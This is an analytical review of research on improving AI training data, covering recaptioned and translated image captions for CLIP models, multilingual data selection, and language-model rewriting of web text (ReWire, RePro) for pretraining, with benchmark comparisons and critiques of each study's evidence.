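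These results are consistent with both hypotheses. A direct test of the first would caption the large pool with several captioners, or with settings that produce more varied text. The team proposed both as future work. Captioning the 1.28 billion images took 4,740 GPU hours, about five times the 960 needed to train a model on them. That much computation is easier to justify if developers reuse the captions for many models.

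### Translating the web

New captions cannot restore everything that filtering removes, because an image may have had a good caption in a language that the filter handles badly. About two-thirds of DataComp's raw pairs have non-English captions, which may contain different information from English ones. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) reports that captions in different languages differ in meaning and expression as well as grammar. That work partly inspired Nguyen's next study.

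In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues tested whether the excluded material could improve results on English tasks. They translated all 128 million captions into English with a model that covers 200 languages, then filtered the pool again with a data filtering network, a CLIP-style model trained specifically to select data.

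Captions originally in English made up 58% of the top 20% before translation and 43% afterwards. Only about two-thirds of the images selected before translation were also selected afterwards.

The team trained CLIP models on the selected web captions in their original languages, on the selected translations, and on both sets together. They also trained on web captions that were already in English. For each training set, the table gives the filter threshold with the best 38-task average. GeoDE contains photographs of common objects from six world regions, and the GeoDE figure is for the region with the lowest accuracy.

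| Training captions | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts | GeoDE | 38-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 31.6% | 26.0% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| Translated | 32.9% | 27.5% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Both | 33.6% | 28.0% | 72.5% | 36.1% |
| English only | 28.3% | 23.6% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Web, 10 times longer | 41.4% | 34.0% | 74.2% | 41.4% |
| Translated, 10 times longer | 42.7% | 34.7% | 77.1% | 41.4% |
| Both, 10 times longer | 45.6% | 36.9% | 77.6% | 43.5% |

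When the team kept the top 30% of each kind, translation improved accuracy in every GeoDE region. The average gain was 4.2 points. Africa had the largest gain, 5.5 points, which the team had not expected because African languages are a small part of the training set.

With ten times as much training, the translated set no longer had an advantage on the 38-task average. It still led on ImageNet, its distribution shifts and GeoDE, but the first two leads shrink to 0.4 and 0.2 points when the filter threshold is set to keep the top 20% of web captions, which gave 42.3% on ImageNet and 34.5% on the shifts. The team reports no error bars for these accuracies, so such small differences may be chance. The lead on GeoDE is clearer, at 2.0 points over the best web-only result.

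Using both sets gave the stronger result, beating the best web-only figures by 3.3 points on ImageNet and 2.1 on the average after the longer training. Many images appear twice in the combined set, once with each caption, and the varied wording could account for part of the gain. When the team kept only one copy of each image, more than half of both gains remained.

### Images, captions and translation errors

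Translating and refiltering a dataset changes both its text and its images. To separate the two effects, Nguyen and colleagues first kept the images selected using their original web captions and replaced only the text with English translations. ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.6% to 30.4%, so translation alone did not help, and the gain required selecting images again.

They then kept the images they had selected using translated captions, but replaced those captions with ones generated by BLIP2. ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, and the 38-task average fell from 35.9% to 33.6%, while retrieval performance rose from 29.6% to 35.0%. The team concluded that more varied images may not be enough without the varied captions that came with them.

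This is weak evidence about the images. The team acknowledges that BLIP2 saw relatively little non-English material in training and may describe unfamiliar scenes badly. BLIP2's captions had also lowered ImageNet accuracy in the earlier study, which used images from ordinary filtering. A cleaner test would use BLIP2 captions for both selections of images, so that only the images differed.

Translation errors add more uncertainty. The translation model mistook a Chinese sentence about a school trip for German, and it turned a Romanian advertisement for a double bed into a "married" bedroom floor. To measure these errors, the team translated 100,000 captions into English and back, then compared the meanings. The average score was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. Bengali scored 0.88, Marathi 0.27 and Chechen 0.06. The method may therefore do little for the languages that filters handle worst.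 Since bad translations also make poor training data, the study may underestimate the value of the original captions.

The content differed by language. Given only the image, a simple classifier correctly identified whether the caption was English 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The captions also remained distinguishable after the team ran both groups through the translator. On a measure where two samples of the same kind of text score about 0.96, English and non-English captions scored 0.62.

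Training on translated captions still worked better than training on web captions when the team used OpenAI's CLIP as the filter, with ImageNet accuracy of 29.2% against 27.3%. Combining the two no longer helped, giving 28.9%. The team did not test filters that work in other ways, such as those that remove images consisting mostly of text.

### Do filters remove useful diversity?

It is still unclear why filters reject useful pairs. Nguyen's explanation is that they overfit to existing benchmarks. That fits DataComp's best baseline, which selects English captions and images that resemble ImageNet's, but it fits the multilingual results less well. A filter that had overfitted to ImageNet would keep pairs that raised ImageNet accuracy, but the filter in those results rejected pairs that raised it once their captions were translated into English.

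A simpler explanation is that the filter worked poorly on captions that weren't in English. Before translation into English, the top-scoring 20% contained about 37% of the pool's English pairs and 12% of its non-English pairs. After translation, it contained about 28% and 17%. Translation errors and real differences in how well captions describe their images may each explain some of the remaining gap.

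The poor result for English-only training is also hard to interpret because the pool held only about 40 million English pairs, which left far fewer to choose from. A company with billions of pages could collect more good English captions instead of translating foreign ones. The study shows that non-English data is valuable when the pool is limited, but it does not compare that data with an equal amount of additional English data.

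### Training on the original languages

Earlier attempts to train on many languages had usually made models worse in English. The multilingual model mSigLIP, for example, was 1.5% less accurate on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this loss of accuracy without using translation. Nguyen's mentor Luke Zettlemoyer was on the team.

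*MetaCLIP 2* selected data by searching each caption for concepts from a list in its language, without using a model to score each pair. The lists covered more than 300 languages and were built from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database. The method kept every pair that mentioned a rare concept and a random share of those that mentioned only common ones. The boundary between rare and common varied by language, so that rare concepts made up the same proportion of matches in each, about 6%. According to the paper's presentation slides, this produced 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English.

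With the largest network size OpenAI used for CLIP, adding data in other languages still lowered English accuracy. With a bigger network, the added data raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%. This agrees with Nguyen's claim that non-English data can help on English tests, and extends it to a far larger scale. But Chuang and colleagues also lengthened training in proportion to the added data, which DataComp's rules forbid, so their result does not show that a developer with a fixed training budget should replace English pairs with non-English ones.

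Nguyen obtained her gains with a much smaller network than the one that failed here. Her models probably succeeded because translation let them learn from foreign images and captions without learning the languages. But those models understand only English, and Chuang and colleagues object that translated captions carry the translator's biases. Their own model set records on several multilingual tests, including 50.2% on a version of ImageNet with category names in many languages.

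Their method still relies on the captions people put on the web. It never selects a pair whose caption matches no listed concept, however good the photograph, so recovering those images would require new captions.

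## Can language models turn ordinary web text into better training data?

Recaptioning let Nguyen keep photographs whose captions would have failed a filter. At Meta she applied the same idea to text, using a language model to rewrite web pages before another model trained on them. The rewritten pages improved results when she mixed them with good original pages, and in most of her comparisons they helped at least as much as doubling the supply of web text. But rewriting took far more computation than training the models she tested, and some of the information in the new pages came from the language model that rewrote them instead of the web.

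### Rewriting responses to instructions

Nguyen first tried this on fine-tuning data. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on pairs of instructions and good responses. Writing these pairs by hand is slow, so developers often use distillation, in which a stronger model writes the responses and the new model learns to imitate them.

In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) started from web pages instead. "Alignment" in the title means following instructions well. The paper does not deal with the wider problem of giving AI systems safe goals. The method works as follows:

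1. Fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples with the roles reversed, so that it reads a response and writes an instruction that could have prompted it. Run it on pages from Dolma, an open collection of web text.
2. Fine-tune another copy of Llama 2 in the normal direction and have it score each pair out of five. Keep only the fives.
3. Give the instruction and the page to Llama 2's chat version, which rewrites the page as a better response.

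Xian Li and colleagues had introduced the generating and scoring steps in 2023, but they did not rewrite their web passages, which restricted them to a paid collection of popular, well-edited sites.

The team tested the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions for which GPT-4 judges whether a model's answer beats that of an older OpenAI model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 won 91.7% of the time when trained on 51,200 pairs. Without the rewriting step it won 87.4%, and with the 41,800 pairs from the 2023 method it won 88.2%. The best rival dataset, conversations shared by ChatGPT users, gave 88.6%. The advantage almost disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model, which won 74.4% of the time, against 74.2% with the best rival dataset.

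The team also tested whether the chat model was drawing on the web pages or only on its earlier training. They gave it 25,600 of the same instructions without the pages and fine-tuned a model on its answers. That model won 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.2% for one trained on rewritten pages, so the pages contributed something. These win rates reflect GPT-4's preferences, which are a weak test of accuracy, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that responses drawn from the web could make a model less factual. They suggest trying the rewritten text in pretraining next.

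### DCLM and the shortage of good pages

Nguyen needed a text counterpart to DataComp to measure the effect on pretraining. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced one, usually called DCLM, and Nguyen was one of its many co-authors. As in DataComp, entrants change only the training data, which they select from a fixed pool. The full pool holds 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl.

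The main score, CORE, averages results on 22 tasks, such as answering science questions and completing everyday descriptions. It rescales each task's accuracy so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect score. Researchers also report accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, where guessing gives about 0.25.

DCLM's best baseline first uses simple rules to remove spam, repetitive pages and duplicates. A small classifier then scores the remaining pages. DCLM's developers trained this classifier to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of clear explanation: answers in a model-written instruction dataset and popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The baseline keeps the top-scoring 10% of pages. In 7-billion-parameter models, keeping 20% instead lowered the CORE score from 0.410 to 0.387.

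Such strict filtering leaves little text. Li and colleagues estimate that removing all near-duplicates from their filtered collection would leave about a trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A developer who runs out of good pages can repeat them or accept worse ones. Earlier research found that repeating data more than about four times brings diminishing returns.

### How ReWire works

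ReWire, introduced in *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), is a third option. It starts with pages that have passed the simple rules but have not yet been filtered by the classifier. Each page goes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with a prompt that describes the page as a draft by an AI assistant. The prompt asks the model to identify the draft's purpose, reason as an expert would about how to achieve it, and then write an improved version. The new version should keep useful details, remove digressions and be no shorter than the draft.

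The team then trains a second classifier, using the same good examples as DCLM's classifier and random rewritten pages as the bad ones. They keep the top 10% of the rewritten text and add it to the top 10% of the original text, so some pages appear in both forms.

At the smallest scale, filtering cuts the pool from 72 billion tokens to 7.2 billion. A model with about 1 billion parameters trains for 28.8 billion tokens, so it trains on each original page four times. Adding 7.2 billion rewritten tokens doubles the dataset to 14.4 billion, which halves the repetition and raises the CORE score from 0.289 to 0.299. Keeping the top 20% of the original pages also gives 14.4 billion tokens, but it lowers the score from 0.289 to 0.282, so reduced repetition alone does not explain the gain.

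The table compares the mixture with filtered web text from the same pool and from a pool twice as large.

| Model size | Web text | Web and rewritten text, equal parts | Web text from a doubled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| 3 billion | 0.362 | 0.364 | 0.369 |
| 7 billion | 0.420 | 0.445 | 0.425 |
| 7 billion, trained twice as long | 0.456 | 0.479 | 0.474 |

The evidence is weakest at the 3-billion scale. An equal mixture of web text and rewritten text gained almost nothing, and the team reached 0.375 only by changing the proportions to 60% web text and 40% rewritten text. The reported gain of 1.3 points depends on that change. The team judged the proportions by the same CORE score that they report, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

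Rewritten text also worked badly without original pages, scoring 0.270 at 1 billion parameters and 0.317 at 3 billion, well below web text alone. This supports Nguyen's general preference for combining human-written and model-written data. The rewritten pages were less varied than the originals, as measured by the number of distinct word pairs.

The largest improvement was on MMLU, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.326 to 0.447, compared with 0.356 with the doubled pool. At smaller scales, a rival dataset, Nemotron-CC by Dan Su and colleagues, gave better results on this test. It includes good web pages followed by model-written questions and answers about them. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained on Nemotron-CC scored 0.380 on MMLU, while the one trained on ReWire's equal mixture scored 0.285. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Nemotron-CC benefits from resembling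 the exam's format. Its CORE score was 0.363, about the same as the equal mixture's and below the adjusted mixture's. Nguyen and colleagues did not test Nemotron-CC at 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether it would still have led on MMLU.

### Where the new text comes from

About 82% of the added documents came from pages that DCLM's classifier would have rejected. This is the paper's main evidence that ReWire recovers useful text from low-quality pages rather than just improving good ones. The figure would be about 90% if a page's original score didn't affect its chance of selection after rewriting, so good originals had only a modest advantage.

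A rewritten page can score highly even when the original contained little worth saving. One source page in the paper is computer-generated spam, made of random words and search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama took only the topic from it and wrote an orderly guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into Microsoft's note-taking program. Another source page is a badly worded article about surgery without blood transfusions. Llama mostly paraphrased it, but added that the approach lowers the risk of complications from transfusions.

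ReWire is therefore partly distillation, which could help explain the large gain on MMLU, a test that rewards factual knowledge. The 2024 study measured this effect by having the chat model answer without the web page, but the ReWire experiments include no such comparison. The team regards text that a model writes from a topic alone as complementary work and did not use it as a baseline. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from discarded pages and how much from a model that Meta had already trained on a huge amount of text.

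The rewriter may also invent facts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and, in response, tested the trained models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, adding rewritten text raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.234 to 0.266 when it had to pick the one true answer. On a group of general knowledge tests, its accuracy rose from 0.513 to 0.543. The 3-billion-parameter model also improved on both.

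These results are good evidence that the errors did not outweigh the benefits on common facts. They are weaker evidence about obscure facts, where a rewriter is more likely to guess and a general test is less likely to detect errors. The team did not check the accuracy of the rewritten pages themselves, and suggests filtering out inaccuracies as future work.

### Does rewriting double the supply?

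Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ReWire "could double the token yield" when developers repeat their data. In her dissertation, Nguyen drops the "could" and writes that the approach helps to double the yield. Most of the results support the claim if it is read as being about benchmark scores. The mixture beat the doubled pool at 1 and 7 billion parameters, and it did so at 3 billion after the team adjusted the proportions. With longer training at 7 billion, however, its lead shrank from 0.020 to 0.005.

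A doubled yield in this sense means that a developer with one pool and a strong rewriter can match a developer with two pools and no rewriter. It does not mean twice as much information from the web. The comparison also leaves out the computing time needed for rewriting. Generating 100 billion tokens took the team about 88,000 hours on H100 data-centre processors, and they generated about 400 billion for their experiments, or roughly 350,000 hours' worth. By DCLM's estimate, training one 7-billion-parameter model at the standard length takes 3,700 hours.

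For a single model of this size, longer training gave a larger gain than rewriting and took much less computing time. Training on the original pages for twice as long raised CORE from 0.420 to 0.456, compared with 0.445 for rewriting, and by DCLM's estimate took only 3,600 extra hours. Rewriting still added 0.023 on top of the longer training, so it makes most sense for developers who have already gotten what they can from training longer.

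The team replies that developers can spread the cost by training many models on the same text, and for more epochs (passes through the data). This is a reasonable answer for a large company. Rewriting a pool also costs the same whatever the size of the model trained on it, so it would take a smaller share of the budget for models much larger than these. And Nguyen has released 44 billion tokens of the rewritten text, which other researchers can use without paying to generate it.

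### A smaller and more faithful rewriter

The released data allowed others to test ReWire against a cheaper method. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, whose first version appeared in October 2025, train a small model to rewrite pages without straying from their content. They begin with a model of 1 or 4 billion parameters and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each rewritten page earns the reward

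$$r = 3\,\Delta q + m + s + \ell$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the change in a quality rating that another model gives on a scale up to 5. The other terms are checks, each equal to 1 if passed and 0 if failed. The new text passes $m$ if it is close enough in meaning to the original, $s$ if it keeps the same structure, and $\ell$ if it is at most 25% longer. A version that raises the rating by one point and passes every check earns 6, as does one that raises it by two points and fails every check.

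Yu and Xiong then followed DCLM's method to train language models on equal parts original and rewritten text. The table shows the models' CORE scores. The RePro results use the 1-billion-parameter rewriter.

| Model size | Web text | With ReWire | With RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.217 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.297 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.354 | 0.356 | 0.367 |

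RePro's gains were more than twice ReWire's at every size. Rewriting a 72-billion-token pool with RePro took 727 H100 hours, including training the rewriter, compared with an estimated 63,360 for ReWire.

Since Yu and Xiong did not have ReWire's code, they sampled from its released data, which came from a different set of pages. They point out that this may have favoured ReWire by giving it a larger combined pool. To remove the difference, they also ran ReWire's approach on their own pool, using the same 4-billion-parameter model they had started from for RePro. A 400-million-parameter model trained on the resulting data scored 0.199, against 0.217 for RePro. The score almost matches the 0.201 from the 70-billion-parameter rewriter, so Nguyen's team might have got similar results with far less computing power, though the evidence comes only from very small models.

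Faithfulness itself seems to have mattered. When Yu and Xiong removed the rewards for meaning, structure and length, the CORE score fell from 0.217 to 0.195. Without any mixing, RePro's text scored 0.202, compared with 0.190 for the original pages and 0.187 for ReWire's text. ReWire's one advantage at 1.4 billion parameters was in world knowledge, where it scored 0.312 to RePro's 0.298. Yu and Xiong attribute this to facts passed on from the 70-billion-parameter rewriter.

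Their experiments also support Nguyen's central claim about discarded pages. Rewriting only the pages that the filter had rejected kept 77% of RePro's improvement over web text, and the rest depended on rewriting pages that were already good.

The comparison is less conclusive for larger models. At 2.8 billion parameters, Yu and Xiong compared the two methods only in equal mixtures, which Nguyen had found to be a poor choice at about that size. Her adjusted mixture gained 0.013 over web text, the same as RePro's gain at 2.8 billion. Yu and Xiong also did not train a 7-billion-parameter model, the size at which ReWire had its best result.

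They also tried to show that rewriting is a better use of computation than longer training. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web text for four times as long scored 0.279, below RePro's 0.297. But to avoid repeating pages too often, they had relaxed the filter to admit 40% of the pool. In the ReWire experiments, a model of the same size scored 0.345 after training for five times the standard length on only the top 10% of a pool about twice as large, with each page used about ten times. Strict filtering with heavy repetition is therefore a much stronger alternative than the one they tested.

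Other recent work also suggests that small models are enough for rewriting web text. According to Yu and Xiong, a 2026 study by Niklaus and colleagues found that about 1 billion parameters is the best size for a rewriter, and a 2025 study found little benefit in going from 3 to 8 billion. If that holds when larger models are trained on the rewritten text, cost will be a much weaker objection to recycling web text than it was to ReWire.

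### Using web pages to teach reasoning

Nguyen has also worked on data for training models to reason. For this work, her dissertation cites *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025), on which she is the sixth author. The paper studies distillation after pretraining, in which a smaller model is trained on the step-by-step solutions, or reasoning traces, of a stronger "teacher" model. Earlier work had found this more effective than reinforcement learning on the smaller model alone, but nobody had systematically studied which traces make the best training data.

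The questions in *NaturalThoughts* come from *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2.8 million questions also derived from web text. A language model searched DCLM's filtered pages for sophisticated reasoning, and models then wrote questions based on what it found, with no human annotation. For *NaturalThoughts*, the researchers collected a strong teacher model's reasoning on these questions, selected among the traces, and analysed what makes them efficient training examples. The web text shapes only the questions, because the reasoning that the smaller model imitates comes from the teacher.
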